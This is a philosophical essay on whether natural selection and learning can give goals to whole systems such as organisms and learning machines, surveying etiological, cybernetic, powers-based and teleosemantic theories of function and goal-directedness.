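# Whether Selection and Learning Can Give Goals to Whole Systems

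## Functions, goals and the processes that stabilise them

Biologists explain the parts of living things by ascribing functions to them, that is, by saying what the parts are for. The kidney is for removing waste from the blood, and haemoglobin is for carrying oxygen to the tissues. In *Function and Teleology*, the philosopher Justin Garson notes that such statements offer an explanation of why the part is there and also set a standard that the part can fail to meet. A kidney with inflamed filters still has the function of filtering, even though it performs it badly.

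Animals seem to have goals as well as parts with functions. When a bird looks for food, the goal appears to belong to the bird, not to its heart or eyes. The most widely held view among philosophers is probably that a history of natural selection gives organs their functions, and a number of philosophers would say something similar about learning and the habits it produces. It is much less settled whether such histories can also give goals to whole systems, such as organisms, colonies and machines that learn. Work on this question comes from the philosophy of biology, theories of how mental states get their content, and more recently the philosophy of AI.

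### A glacier, a heart and a thrush

A glacier responds to its surroundings in complicated ways, but there is nothing it ought to be doing, so a glacier that melts away has not failed. A heart that stops pumping has malfunctioned, and a cardiologist who says so is reporting a fact about the heart. But nobody thinks the heart is pursuing a goal. A thrush foraging on a lawn does seem to be pursuing one. If it spends the morning on a patch with no worms, its foraging has failed, even if its eyes, legs and heart worked perfectly.

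*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) uses the glacier to show that some activity can't be judged by any standard, and the heart to show that a thing can be judged by a standard without being an agent. The thrush is a harder case, because a sceptic can reply that its foraging routine is just another trait, with the function of getting food. On this view, a trait failed to do its job on the wormless lawn, and nothing else needs saying. Anyone who thinks the bird itself has a goal needs to explain what that adds.

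A norm, in Butlin's broad sense, is any non-arbitrary standard by which an activity counts as correct, or as better or worse. The standard need not be moral. Grading glaciers by how fast they reach the sea would be arbitrary, because the grades would reflect the grader's decision and nothing about glaciers. A function is what a part or trait is supposed to do, so that it can fail or malfunction. A whole-system goal is an outcome that sets a standard of success for the activity of a system as a whole, and not only for one of its parts. By this definition, the system need not have the outcome in mind, though philosophers disagree about whether it must at least represent the outcome somehow.

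Functions and goals are easy to confuse. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, observes that we can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for but not what their goal is, because we attribute goals to behaviour and processes, and antlers are neither. When a behaviour has a goal, we can usually attribute that goal to the animal too. If the goal of a swallow's migration is to reach warmer country, then that is also the swallow's goal in flying south. Functions often cannot be attributed to the animal in this way.

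Even a single behaviour can have a goal that differs from its function. Freshwater plankton rise and sink over the day, which keeps the light around them roughly constant. The philosopher Larry Wright took constant light to be the movement's goal and a steady supply of oxygen to be its function. Okasha thinks the benefit was more likely something such as escape from predators, but he agrees that a behaviour may track an outcome that is only correlated with the benefit that explains why the behaviour evolved.

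A stabilising process is one through which a feature persists because of its effects. Natural selection is the standard example and learning from feedback is another. Butlin describes both with the same elements, while granting that the analogy between them is imperfect. An entity with features that can change receives inputs from an environment. Its features determine its outputs, and feedback from the environment determines which features stay. In natural selection, the entity is a population, the features are the traits of its members, and the feedback is the number of offspring that the bearers of each trait leave. In learning, the entity is an animal's mind or a computer system. Its features are dispositions to behave, or the connection strengths ("weights") in an artificial neural network, and the feedback might be a taste, a pain, a correction or a score.

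"Feedback" in this sense means whatever comes back from the environment and determines what persists. Engineers use the word differently of a thermostat, which switches the heating on when the room cools. This changes the room but not how the thermostat works, however well or badly the thermostat performs.

### Explaining a thing by its effects

Function statements raise an old puzzle. They explain why the kidney is there by saying that it filters blood, but a kidney has to be in the body before it can filter anything, so something later seems to be causing something earlier.

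Human action raises no such difficulty, because a person who exercises for the sake of her health acts on a thought about health that comes before the exercise. Some philosophers applied this model to nature. Aquinas inferred that an intelligent being directs natural things to their ends. On one reading, Kant kept the link between purpose and a designing mind but treated talk of natural purposes as a guide to research rather than as part of a causal explanation.

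Natural selection can explain a trait by its effects without appealing to a mind. Garson, in a 2024 restatement of the theory he defends, uses the example of zebra stripes. On the leading hypothesis, tsetse flies avoid landing on striped surfaces, so striped zebras left more offspring than stripeless ones, and zebra populations have stripes today as a result. The effect of earlier stripes explains the presence of later ones, so every cause comes before its effect. Philosophers use the term "consequence etiology" for such a causal history, in which something exists or persists because of what earlier instances of it brought about.

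Garson counts selection as only part of the cause of the stripes. Selection helps explain why the trait is present in the population at all, but it need not explain why every member has it. For example, about one per cent of male ruffs, a wading bird, mimic females, and the unusual features of these males have functions although hardly any ruffs have them.

A quicker reply to the puzzle, which Tugby gives in *Teleology*, is that a knife can have the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything, and in that case there is no future cutting to cause anything. This seems right, but it doesn't answer the explanatory question, since someone who asks why zebras have stripes wants to know how the stripes got there.

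### Wright's analysis and the leaking hose

Wright turned the idea of a consequence etiology into a definition in a 1973 paper, "Functions", which Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits with re-orienting the whole debate. To say that the function of X is Z, on Wright's analysis, is to make two claims together:

- X is there because it does Z.
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

The heart satisfies both clauses for pumping. Hearts are there because they pump, and the pumping results from the heart's being there. For the thumping noise only the second clause holds, since hearts make the noise but do not exist because of it. So the analysis separates a function from a mere side effect, which any theory of function has to do. It also covers artefacts. Windscreen wipers are on the car because they clear water, although here the "because" runs through the intentions of the people who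 built the car. Wright wanted this generality. (He gave goal-directed behaviour an analysis of its own.)

Wright's analysis is so general that it gives functions to things that seem to have none. In 1976 Christopher Boorse described a laboratory hose that springs a leak and gives off a noxious gas. Any scientist who comes to seal the leak breathes the gas and passes out. The leak is still there because it knocks people out, and people pass out because it is there. This satisfies both clauses of Wright's analysis, so knocking out scientists counts as the leak's function, which seems absurd. Boorse also pointed out that obesity can make a person sedentary, and being sedentary keeps the person obese, but producing inactivity is not the function of obesity. Mark Bedau later added the example of a stick that floats down a stream, brushes against a rock and stays pinned there by the backwash it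 creates.

The gas leak persists because of its effects, but there is no norm for it to violate. If the gas thinned out and a scientist managed to mend the hose, the leak would be gone, but nothing would have malfunctioned. This matters for whole systems as much as for their parts. If persisting because of one's effects were enough for having a goal, the pinned stick would have the goal of staying pinned, and the notion of a goal would be of little use.

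### Selected effects

Many philosophers took the hose to show that the definition should require selection. The result was the selected-effects theory, on which the function of a trait is the effect for which selection favoured it. Neander, in *Functions as Selected Effects*, defends it in nearly those words. A fuller version of hers, which Buller (1998), in *Etiological Theories of Function*, quotes, identifies an item's function with what earlier items of the same type did to help the organism's ancestors survive and reproduce, where this help caused selection of the underlying genes. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives a more general definition. Roughly, an item has a function if it is a copy, or a copy of a copy, of earlier items that performed that function, and if it exists because they did. (She adds a clause for items that get their functions from the devices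 that produce them.)

The leak no longer counts as having a function, because it is not a copy of earlier leaks and was not selected over rival leaks that were worse at disabling scientists.

The theory also explains malfunction. A heart has the function of pumping because of its ancestry, but its ability to pump depends on its present condition, so a diseased heart can have a function it cannot perform. Millikan uses this point to criticise accounts that consider only what a thing does now. Robert Cummins, for instance, explains functions as contributions to some capacity of a larger system, and on his account clouds arguably have the function of making rain within the water cycle. Millikan accepts that clouds function *as* rain producers but denies that they have a purpose. Functions also cannot be identified by what usually happens, because sperm have the function of fertilising eggs even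 though very few ever do.

Critics objected that William Harvey discovered the function of the heart in the seventeenth century, knowing nothing of natural selection, so selection can hardly be what "function" means. Millikan replies that she is saying what functions are, as a chemist says water is H2O, and is not reporting what anyone has in mind. Neander disagrees about method, since she thinks conceptual analysis has a proper place in the philosophy of science, but she takes the relevant concept to be that of modern biologists, not Harvey's. Either reply seems enough to answer the objection.

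The segregation distorter gene in fruit flies presents a more instructive difficulty. In males that carry one copy, it disrupts the production of sperm that carry its rival, so that it ends up in 95 to 99 per cent of the working sperm. This disruption explains why the gene survives, yet biologists do not call it a function. Buller reports that Godfrey-Smith's remedy is to require that a trait contribute to the fitness of the larger system that contains it. (Buller would keep this requirement and drop the one about selection, so that a heritable trait with no rivals could still have a function.) The remedy brings the whole organism into the definition of what its parts are for, but only as the thing that benefits, and the definition does not ascribe any goal to the organism.

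Learning complicates the theory further because learning within a lifetime need not involve anything like reproduction. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, therefore widens the theory so that a trait can acquire a function by outlasting its rivals within a population, even if nothing is copied. For example, if a baby develops a habit of crying piercingly because that brings its father sooner than a milder cry does, the piercing cry has acquired a new function. The wider theory risks wrongly assigning a function to the hardness of rocks on a beach, because hard rocks outlast soft ones. Garson relies on the words "in a population" to exclude the rocks, and concedes that his earlier explanations of this condition created new problems.

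Butlin instead follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea and simply lists natural selection and learning from feedback as processes that can give rise to functions. Unlike a leak, both build up complex adaptations and let a system bring about outcomes robustly. Butlin adds that capacities to learn are products of selection or design and so have functions of their own. This is some reason to trust the list, although a critic could fairly ask for one principle that covers everything on it.

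### Why goals dropped out of view

From the 1940s to the early 1970s, philosophers were at least as interested in goals as in functions. Many of them drew on cybernetics, the study of control and self-correction in machines and animals, and their stock examples were the regulation of water in the blood and the heat-seeking missile. Interest in goals then declined. Garson attributes this partly to the growing influence of evolutionary thinking in the philosophy of biology and partly to flaws in the existing analyses of goal-directedness. Okasha also mentions the decline of cybernetics, and suggests another cause: philosophers of science wanted to analyse the terms that scientists use, and they believed that working biologists talk about functions every day and about goals much less.

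The change left a gap. Philosophers generally ascribe biological functions to parts, and the selected-effects theory explains a part by its past contribution to the organism's survival and reproduction. It is tempting to conclude that survival and reproduction must then be the goal of the organism. But this does not follow. Every organ of the thrush may owe its existence to the help it gave the thrush's ancestors in reproducing, and it is a further claim that the thrush's own activity succeeds or fails by that measure. (For those who hold, with Tugby, that functions themselves depend on goals, the neglect of goals is more serious still.)

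Philosophers have proposed several ways to fill the gap. Ernest Nagel and the writers influenced by cybernetics based goals on present behaviour, specifically a system's tendency to reach the same end by different routes and despite disturbance. In teleosemantics, which derives the content of internal states from functions, it is natural to assign functions to an animal's parts and to treat the animal's goal as what one of its inner states represents as something to be brought about. Shea ascribes "task functions" to outcomes that a system produces robustly and that were either stabilised by selection, learning or survival or intended by a designer. Butlin argues that a whole system acquires a goal only through learning or selection that is sensitive to how present outputs serve later success. Defenders of the organisational account base a living thing's goal on how it maintains itself rather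 than on past selection. Others regard goals as belonging to a way of interpreting a system, which is apt only where the system's aims fit together well enough to give it some unity of purpose.

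## Goals as a pattern in a system's present behaviour

A heat-seeking missile changes course when its target swerves, much as a falcon does when its prey turns. From the 1940s, some scientists and philosophers argued that this behaviour is enough to give both of them goals. On their view, a whole system has a goal because of how it behaves now, whatever its past. The falcon's evolution and the missile's design explain only how each came to behave as it does.

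### From gunnery to Nagel

The modern version of this view starts with *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the paper grew out of wartime research. Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build a device that would use tracking data to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* studies an object through its output, meaning any change it produces in its surroundings, and through the relation of that output to its input, meaning any outside event that modifies the object. The method does not require the object to be alive.

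Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tied purposeful behaviour to negative feedback in the engineer's sense, where some of a machine's output returns as input and limits further output. They also thought the purpose was in the machine itself. Rosenblueth and Wiener argued in 1950 that a weapon might pursue victims its designer never meant it to harm, and that the designer's intentions would then not determine its goal.

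Philosophers then tried to define the relevant kind of behaviour exactly. Tugby traces the work through Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) and R. B. Braithwaite's *Scientific Explanation* (1953) to Ernest Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961). Two notions came out of it:

- **Plasticity:** the system reaches the same outcome from different starting positions or by different causal routes.
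- **Persistence:** when something inside or outside the system disturbs it, within a certain range, the system makes changes that keep it on course for the outcome.

A disturbance here is anything that would prevent the outcome if the system did not compensate. Sommerhoff defined his terms by what a system would do if conditions were different. Braithwaite called a system plastic if it attains its end under more than one set of surrounding conditions.

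Neither definition uses the word "goal" or a related word such as "purpose" or "intention". If the definitions work, talk of goals is a convenient way of describing a complicated pattern of ordinary causes. The definitions also make goals testable. Without knowing anything about a falcon's brain, an experimenter can put the bird down in different parts of a field, or move its prey, and see whether it still reaches the prey.

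### Blood at 90 per cent water

Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* describes Nagel's best-known example, the regulation of water in the blood. A mammal's blood is about 90 per cent water. The kidneys remove water from it and the muscles release water into it.

If a horse drank from a stream and its kidneys and muscles carried on at their earlier rates, the proportion of water in its blood would climb above 90 per cent and stay there. Nagel calls this sort of change a "primary variation", meaning one that would take the system out of its usual state if everything else in the system stayed the same. But the kidneys remove water faster and the muscles release it more slowly, so the proportion comes back down. If the horse then gallops and sweats, both rates shift the other way. The blood returns to 90 per cent from above and from below, which is plasticity, and it does so after each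 disturbance, which is persistence.

A system can compensate for only a limited range of changes. If a horse finds no water for a week, no adjustment by its kidneys will save it. Nagel therefore thought that goal-directedness comes in degrees, depending on how wide a range of primary variations a system can cope with, and he doubted that it begins at any sharp point.

The system in this example, made up of the kidneys, muscles and blood, is only part of the horse. On Nagel's account, the horse itself has a goal only if the whole animal reaches some outcome plastically and persistently. The obvious candidate is survival. So whole systems can have goals on this account, but their subsystems can have them just as readily.

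### Functions as contributions to goals

The selected-effects theory bases a part's function on what earlier parts like it did. Nagel started instead with the whole system. He held that ascribing a function to a part presupposes that the system containing it has a goal to which the part contributes. Boorse, who devised the leaking hose example, developed this idea in 1976. On his analysis, a heart is performing the function of pumping if its pumping is helping the animal achieve one of its goals.

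That makes functions easy to come by. A pocketbook that stops a bullet has performed a function for the soldier carrying it. Boorse replies that performing a function once is different from having it. In biology, where he takes the ultimate goals of an organism to be survival and reproduction, a normal function is a contribution to those goals that is statistically typical for parts of that type, within an age group of one sex of a species. A diseased heart malfunctions because it belongs to a type that typically pumps. (A wooden spoon cannot pump either, but spoons don't typically pump.)

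Critics objected that if a pandemic stopped most hearts, failing to pump would be typical, yet those hearts would surely be defective. Boorse answers by taking the statistics over a longer period, apparently anywhere from two lifetimes to a thousand years. This reintroduces some history, but only of what hearts have usually done, which doesn't explain why there are hearts. He also accepts that if enough people wear glasses, supporting them becomes a normal function of the nose.

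Corey Maley and Gualtiero Piccinini later revived the approach, defining functions as regular contributions to the goals of organisms. Piccinini explains in *Teleological Functions* that the approach is attractive because neuroscientists usually don't know the selection history of the mechanisms they study and may be unable to find out. He also describes a flaw that Elselijn Kingma pointed out to him in the earlier version. A stomach full of food may stop digesting because its owner is running hard or because poison has paralysed it. It contributes equally little in both cases, but only the poisoned stomach is malfunctioning. Piccinini now uses trade-offs to distinguish the two cases. The runner's blood has gone to the legs, where it is needed more urgently, but no such trade-off explains the paralysis.

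The repair seems right about stomachs. But "more urgent" assumes that the organism's goals have an order of priority, and plasticity and persistence do not give them one. More generally, if functions depend on goals, any doubt about whether wholes really have goals is also a doubt about whether their parts have functions. Boorse wrote little about what a goal is.

In *Teleological functional explanations*, Capraru tries to combine this tradition with its rival. He defines a "homestate" as a state or set of states that a system tends to reach from many starting points and despite disturbance, partly because the system adjusts. On his analysis, a trait has the function of producing an effect when the causal explanation of the trait's origin places it under a certain norm. The norm is to produce that effect and thereby contribute to the homestates of whatever produced the trait, usually the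 organism.

One motive is a case that Philip Kitcher raised against theories that require recent selection. In it, moths have a wing pattern that hides them. A few moths with better patterns appeared recently, but insecticide happened to kill them all. The old pattern has therefore lasted through this recent period by accident rather than selection, yet it still seems to be for camouflage. Capraru can agree, since the pattern exists partly because it helped earlier moths reach their homestates of survival and reproduction.

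However, he does not think that homestates are goals in the full sense, and he chose a new word to avoid suggesting that they are. The norm in his theory comes from history, and present behaviour only restricts which histories count. The theory explains what a moth's wings are supposed to do, but it doesn't follow that the moth is supposed to survive.

### The ball in the bowl

A ball in a bowl rolls back to the bottom whichever way you push it, so its behaviour is plastic and persistent, but hardly anyone thinks it has the goal of getting there. Nagel saw this problem, since nearly every process that restores an equilibrium behaves similarly, and a concept of goals that covered them all would be useless.

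He therefore added that the variables involved must be independent. In a steam engine with a Watt governor, weighted arms spread outward as the engine speeds up, which reduces the supply of steam. When the governor is detached, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms. The ball does not meet this condition, because the laws of motion link the force that returns it to the force that displaces it.

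Bedau considers several interpretations of this condition and finds a problem with each. If it requires only two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band satisfies it, because gravity and the local temperature (which changes the band's length) vary separately. If it requires two independent restoring forces, a steel pendulum swinging above a magnet has them. Requiring the restoring forces to work in coordination would exclude Nagel's own example, because the kidneys and muscles each respond only to the state of the blood and are no more coordinated than gravity and the magnet. Requiring the disturbing and restoring forces to be independent is worse still, because in a system that works well, they match.

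Nagel's last version allowed for this match, provided the system's own structure brings it about. Bedau replies that the same is true of the bowl, because the ball no longer comes back if the bowl is smashed.

Another option is to require negative feedback, with a part that detects the system's current state and alters the output accordingly. None of these pendulums has such a part. Capraru makes a similar distinction with an example from Ralph Barton Perry, who wrote in 1917 that a candle flame straightens after a gust because of buoyancy, not because it adjusts. This seems to me the best available repair, though much now depends on defining adjustment without mentioning goals.

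Bedau himself thinks the ball has no goal because its behaviour is of no value to anything. He imagines a creature that keeps its balance with a small ball in a bowl-shaped organ. The ball moves exactly as before, but it now belongs to a goal-directed system because the creature benefits. Accepting this means giving up on defining goals in purely descriptive terms. It also requires an account of what can benefit, and Bedau assumes without much argument that plants can benefit and stones cannot.

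Tugby suggests that one might accept the ball as goal-directed to a very low degree. But a goal is meant to set a standard of success, and if a piece of chewing gum holds the ball halfway up the side, the ball hardly seems to have failed at anything. Malfunction raises the same difficulty in less trivial cases. A thermostat with a damaged sensor may hold a room at 30°C as plastically and persistently as it once held it at 20°C. Going by its present behaviour, the thermostat now has 30°C as its goal and is achieving it.

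### Goals that nothing reaches

A chemist may spend years looking for an element that does not exist. No route leads to the discovery, so the search cannot be plastic with respect to it, and no signals from the element can guide the search. Even when the goal does exist, failure is a problem for a theory based on patterns of success. The philosopher Israel Scheffler described a cat crouching at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The cat's behaviour is compatible with its being after a mouse or any of several other things.

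The natural repair is to consider what the cat would do if a mouse came out. The cat would catch it, even if it had to give chase. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, argues that such counterfactual definitions fail in the same ways as counterfactual definitions of dispositions such as fragility or being electrically live.

C. B. Martin gave a counterexample to the proposal that a wire is live if and only if current would flow when a conductor touched it. He imagined a device, the "electro-fink", that cuts the power at the instant of contact, so the wire is live even though no current would flow if a conductor touched it. Similarly, a cat might be after a mouse but lose interest when the mouse appears, because the cat's owner puts down some salmon at that moment.

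David Lewis proposed avoiding this problem for dispositions by stipulating that the object keeps the relevant internal properties for long enough. One could likewise stipulate that the cat's psychology stays the same. But this doesn't rule out interference that works without changing the internal properties. Boron rods stop a chain reaction in a uranium pile by absorbing radiation, without changing the uranium's disposition to react. Similarly, strange shadows might mislead a bird of prey so that it only ever wounds its victims, although its goal is to kill them.

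The definition can also include too much. Lewis described a styrofoam dish that is not fragile but makes such an irritating noise when struck that a bystander would tear it apart. Because the dish would break if struck, the definition wrongly counts it as fragile. Similarly, Scheffler's cat would go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, so the definition wrongly makes cream the goal of its crouching.

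Adding "provided that nothing gets in the way" does not fix the definition. A complete list of obstacles would never end. If an obstacle is whatever prevents the outcome, the definition means only that the outcome would happen unless something prevented it. If an obstacle is whatever frustrates the cat's goal, the definition is circular.

Tugby takes the repeated failure of counterfactual definitions as a reason to try the reverse order of explanation, in which the cat would chase the mouse because it has the goal. He does not claim to have shown that no counterfactual definition could succeed. Many philosophers now think of dispositions as irreducible "powers", real properties whose nature is to be directed at some outcome. Salt has the power to dissolve even if it stays dry for ever. Tugby proposes that a goal-directed system is a complex one with plastic and persistent powers, and that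 its goal is whatever those powers are directed at. A system can therefore have a goal it never reaches, because any power can go unexercised or meet with interference.

In his book, he appeals to Platonism to explain how a power can be directed at an outcome that never occurs. On this view, types of event exist whether or not any event of that type ever happens, so a power can be directed at the type. He thinks this might even cover someone who tries to accelerate a spaceship past the speed of light, which is physically impossible. He is less sure about an attempt to prove a false mathematical conjecture, where success is logically impossible, and allows that such cases may need a separate account.

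In a 2025 review of Tugby's book, the philosopher Alexander Bird suggests that ordinary properties together with laws of nature could also explain anything that powers explain in the actual world. He also describes two thermostats of the same design. The printing around the dial of the first has slipped, so when someone sets it to 20, it heats the room to 18°C. The second has correct printing and is set to 18. They have the same powers and are doing the same thing, but only the first is failing to achieve its goal.

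A defender of powers could answer that the goal is the user's. That is plausible for thermostats, though it gives up the claim that the machine's goal is wholly its own. The cat raises a further difficulty, because it presumably has the power to find cream as well as the power to catch mice. Tugby distinguishes active powers from latent ones, and he could say that only the power to catch mice is active at the mousehole. But the crouching looks the same either way, so he would still have to explain what makes that power the active one, which is very close to the question Scheffler asked.

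### Attractors, and goals that compete

Most animals tend towards more than one outcome. Capraru mentions antelopes, for which safety and a full stomach are both homestates, though they cannot always have both. A theory of present behaviour can ascribe both goals to an antelope. But if a hungry antelope stays in cover all day, it achieves one goal and misses the other, and the theory does not determine how well the antelope as a whole has done.

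In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, Heylighen restates the view in the mathematics of dynamical systems. An attractor is a set of states that a system tends to reach from many different starting points, which make up its basin of attraction. Heylighen identifies a goal with an attractor that is far from equilibrium, meaning roughly that the system needs a continuing flow of energy or matter to stay there. Plasticity and persistence follow, since the system tends to return to the attractor after a disturbance that leaves it within the basin.

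The condition excludes the ball, which needs no supply of energy to lie at the bottom of a bowl. It may not exclude a candle flame, which burns only while wax and oxygen reach it and recovers its shape after a gust. Competing goals also remain a problem. A large enough push can send a system out of one basin and into another, and the equations are the same whether we say that it failed to reach its old goal or that it acquired a new one. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama treat goals as transient attractors, which come and go within an animal's activity, but they rely on the animal's self-maintenance to relate those goals to one another.

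Heylighen argues that resilient attractors tend to form by themselves in complex networks of chemical reactions. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* (Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen, 2021) develops this idea. Earlier accounts of the origin of life began with sets of molecules that catalyse one another's production, but these sets tend to be unstable and to depend too much on their surroundings. The paper instead uses a mathematical framework that specifies when a network of reactions can maintain itself. If the paper is right to call such networks goal-directed, the first goals could have existed before natural selection had anything to work on.

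### Direction from outside

Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock look for the source of direction in a system's surroundings. In "Upper-directed systems" (2012), McShea argued that a goal-directed entity sits inside a larger field that guides it. A bacterium swimming towards food is inside a much larger chemical gradient. Wherever it starts, and wherever a current carries it, it is usually still in the gradient and can follow it again. The same goes for a torpedo that homes in on the sound of a ship. The size of the field thus explains plasticity and persistence, which Nagel had only described. Babcock has since extended the idea to non-living nature, where gravity might direct a ball in a bowl, if only slightly.

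This usefully corrects theories that explain goals only by what is inside the system. But a dead bacterium in the same gradient goes nowhere, so the field cannot fully explain why a live one swims towards the food. A gradient of some harmless-tasting poison would guide the bacterium just as well, and the field gives no reason to call the result a mistake. The chemist's search is even harder to explain, because no field spreads out from an element that does not exist. If something in the chemist's brain directs the search instead, one still has to explain what makes it a search for that element.

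## Functions of parts, and goals as what a part represents

When a chemist is looking for an element, some state of the chemist's brain represents finding it and directs the work in the laboratory. Philosophers use the term "directive representation" for a state that represents something to bring about, such as a desire or a command. If other animals have such states too, an animal's goal might simply be what one of those states represents.

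On this view, purpose in nature belongs first to parts, because inner states get their functions from selection or learning and represent outcomes by virtue of those functions. A thrush, for example, has the goal of finding worms because something in its brain represents getting worms as the thing to do.

This view handles well the cases that were problems for definitions based on present behaviour. A cat that wants a mouse still wants it when no mouse appears, and cream is not the cat's goal just because the cat would also chase cream. A ball in a bowl has no inner state that represents the bottom, so on this view the bottom is not its goal.

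The view also explains why a well-adapted animal need not have survival as its goal. William James complained in 1890 that Darwinians treat survival as a standard the animal is supposed to meet. He wrote that survival, considered physically, comes in "only as an hypothesis made by an onlooker about the future", though he allowed that the onlooker might be the animal itself. *Normativity without Artifice* (Bauer 2007) quotes this passage and raises a wider worry. A sceptic can agree that some lineages lasted and others died out, and still deny that this sets any standard of success. Anyone who accepts the sceptic's position should also doubt that a diseased heart is failing, so people who rely on selection to give parts their functions cannot comfortably use James's argument.

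### The frog and the fly

A theory that bases goals on representations has to explain what makes a brain state represent anything. Teleosemantics appeals to functions, because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it, which explains how a brain state can be mistaken. The simpler proposal that a brain state represents whatever causes it doesn't allow for mistakes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), Joan sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. On the simpler proposal, her belief means "a cat or a small fox", so it is true.

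The standard example is a frog that shoots out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. Its visual system produces a signal, and motor mechanisms respond by launching the tongue. Millikan calls the visual system the producer of the signal and the motor mechanisms its consumer. To find out what the signal means, she first identifies the consumer's function, which is to feed the frog. She then looks at the past occasions on which such mechanisms fed the frog's ancestors and so spread through the population. Responding to the signal helped on those occasions because there was food at that place and time. The signal therefore means, roughly, that there is frog food here now.

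*Teleosemantics* (Papineau 2016) gives a general version of a similar view. Suppose a consumer whose biological purpose is to achieve some end E responds to a state R with behaviour B. Then R represents whatever condition ensures that B brings about E. Vervet monkeys look up when they hear one of their alarm calls, which is the right response to an eagle. The call means "eagle" even if clouds and low-flying aeroplanes set it off most of the time, because looking up at those does not benefit the monkeys.

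Neander looks instead at the part that produces the signal. On her theory, a perceptual state represents what the visual system has the function of responding to. A frog's eyes and brain cannot detect how nutritious something is, so selection cannot have favoured a response to nutrition. The signal means only that something small, dark and moving is there. A healthy frog that snaps at a drifting speck of dirt has made a mistake according to Millikan but not according to Neander. Her theory still allows for mistakes, for instance when frogs with damage to a brain region called the thalamus try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

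### Reports and orders

As described so far, the frog's signal only indicates that something is there, which is different from representing a goal. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, explains the difference with shopping lists. A list of things to buy is directive, so if the bag does not match it, the shopper has made a mistake. A list of what is already in the bag is descriptive, so if the two do not match, the mistake is in the list.

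Teleosemantics describes this difference in terms of functions. According to *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery*, the producer of a descriptive sign has the job of making the sign match the world, so that the consumer can do its own job. With a directive sign, the consumer's job is to make the world match the sign.

Millikan thinks that the most primitive representations both report a fact and direct an action. She calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. A honey bee's waggle dance shows other bees where nectar is and sends them there. The frog's signal plausibly means both that food is over there and that the tongue should go there. Representations that only report or only direct require at least a simple kind of inference, because an animal can use a report only by combining it with a goal, or an order only by combining it with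 facts.

This gives even a frog a goal of sorts, but it may give goals to too many things. Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if simple representations have this double content, the core principles of teleosemantics imply that every representation has it. A visual state that registers the edge of a table would then be partly directive. Anyone who explains goals by directive content needs to avoid that result, because otherwise representing a table is no longer clearly different from aiming at one.

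Orders are hard to tell from reports in other cases too. An inner state that makes a rat turn left might be an order to turn left or a report that turning left has a high value. Butlin raises this problem in "Directive Content" (2020) and observes that philosophers do not know what determines which it is.

### What a desire is supposed to produce

Papineau's account of desire connects functions to goals most directly. He holds that a desire's satisfaction condition, or what has to happen for the desire to be satisfied, is the effect that the desire has the biological purpose of producing. Selection favoured the ability to form a desire for food because the desire led our ancestors to get food, so getting food satisfies it. Learning can also give a desire its purpose within a lifetime, and the relevant effect is then one that rewarded the individual in the past.

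In his earlier work, Papineau then derived the content of beliefs from that of desires. Suppose that a hungry man goes to the fridge because of a certain belief. His trip will satisfy his desire if there is food in the fridge, so that is what he believes. (In practice he relies on many beliefs at once, including one about where the fridge is, and Papineau has to compare different sets of beliefs to separate their contents.)

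A desire for food makes the body move, and if all goes well, food goes in, the gut takes up nutrients and the animal eventually has more offspring. Selection favoured the desire for all of these effects, so why is it a desire for food and not for offspring? Papineau answers that each component has a specific function, which is the most immediate effect it is supposed to produce as an undivided part of a larger system. The heart's specific function is to pump. It also helps to circulate oxygen, but if no oxygen circulates, the problem may be in the lungs. Similarly, the specific function of a desire for water is to get water into the body. The desire has performed that function even if the stomach then malfunctions and the water does no good.

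This agrees with the ordinary thought that a thirsty animal wants water, whatever happens to its descendants. But the test seems to exclude too much. A monkey with broken legs may get no water even though its desire for water does everything a desire can do. By the reasoning that excluded survival, getting water isn't the desire's function either, and its function is only something like sending signals to muscles. Papineau could reply that thirst produces different movements on different occasions, and that getting water is the earliest effect its successes have in common. That reply is reasonable, but it brings back the idea Nagel's generation started with, of reaching one outcome by various routes.

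Some desires have no suitable history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John, who wants to bury his broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree. No earlier desire of this kind helped anyone to reproduce, and none rewarded John. People also want sunny weather, which their wanting cannot produce. Papineau can say that basic desires and beliefs give content to the concepts that make them up, and that people then recombine those concepts into new desires. This is the least developed part of the theory, and nobody has worked it out in full. The theory's account of the chemist's search also depends on it, since no desire for a non-existent element has ever led to finding it.

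### Dretske's bird

Fred Dretske wanted to know how the content of an inner state could make a difference to behaviour. For him, an action is behaviour that thought governs, and it is not enough that a thinker does something. "The thinking must explain the doing," he wrote in a 1999 paper that Bauer quotes. As Butlin presents the theory, an output of type B counts as an action when an inner state produces it through a connection that meets three conditions:

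- Inner states of some type R correlate with a feature E of the environment.
- The system learns to produce outputs of type B when it is in an R-state.
- This learning happens partly because R-states correlate with E.

A hypothetical bird pecks at things as it explores, and its visual system enters a certain state whenever red pellets are in view. The pellets taste good, so the bird gradually comes to peck at them selectively. Learning has connected the visual state to pecking because the state occurs when red pellets are present. If it had occurred with passing shadows instead, pecking would not have brought the taste. The state now has the function of indicating red pellets, and for Dretske this means that it represents them. The bird eats because it "thinks" that red pellets are in front of it.

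Dretske distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig 1993) illustrates the difference with a thermostat. A fall in temperature below 68°F triggers the thermostat to turn on the heater. The structuring cause is that somebody earlier wired the thermostat that way, which explains why it turns on the heater and not the washing machine. In the bird, the structuring cause is the past correlation between the visual state and the pellets.

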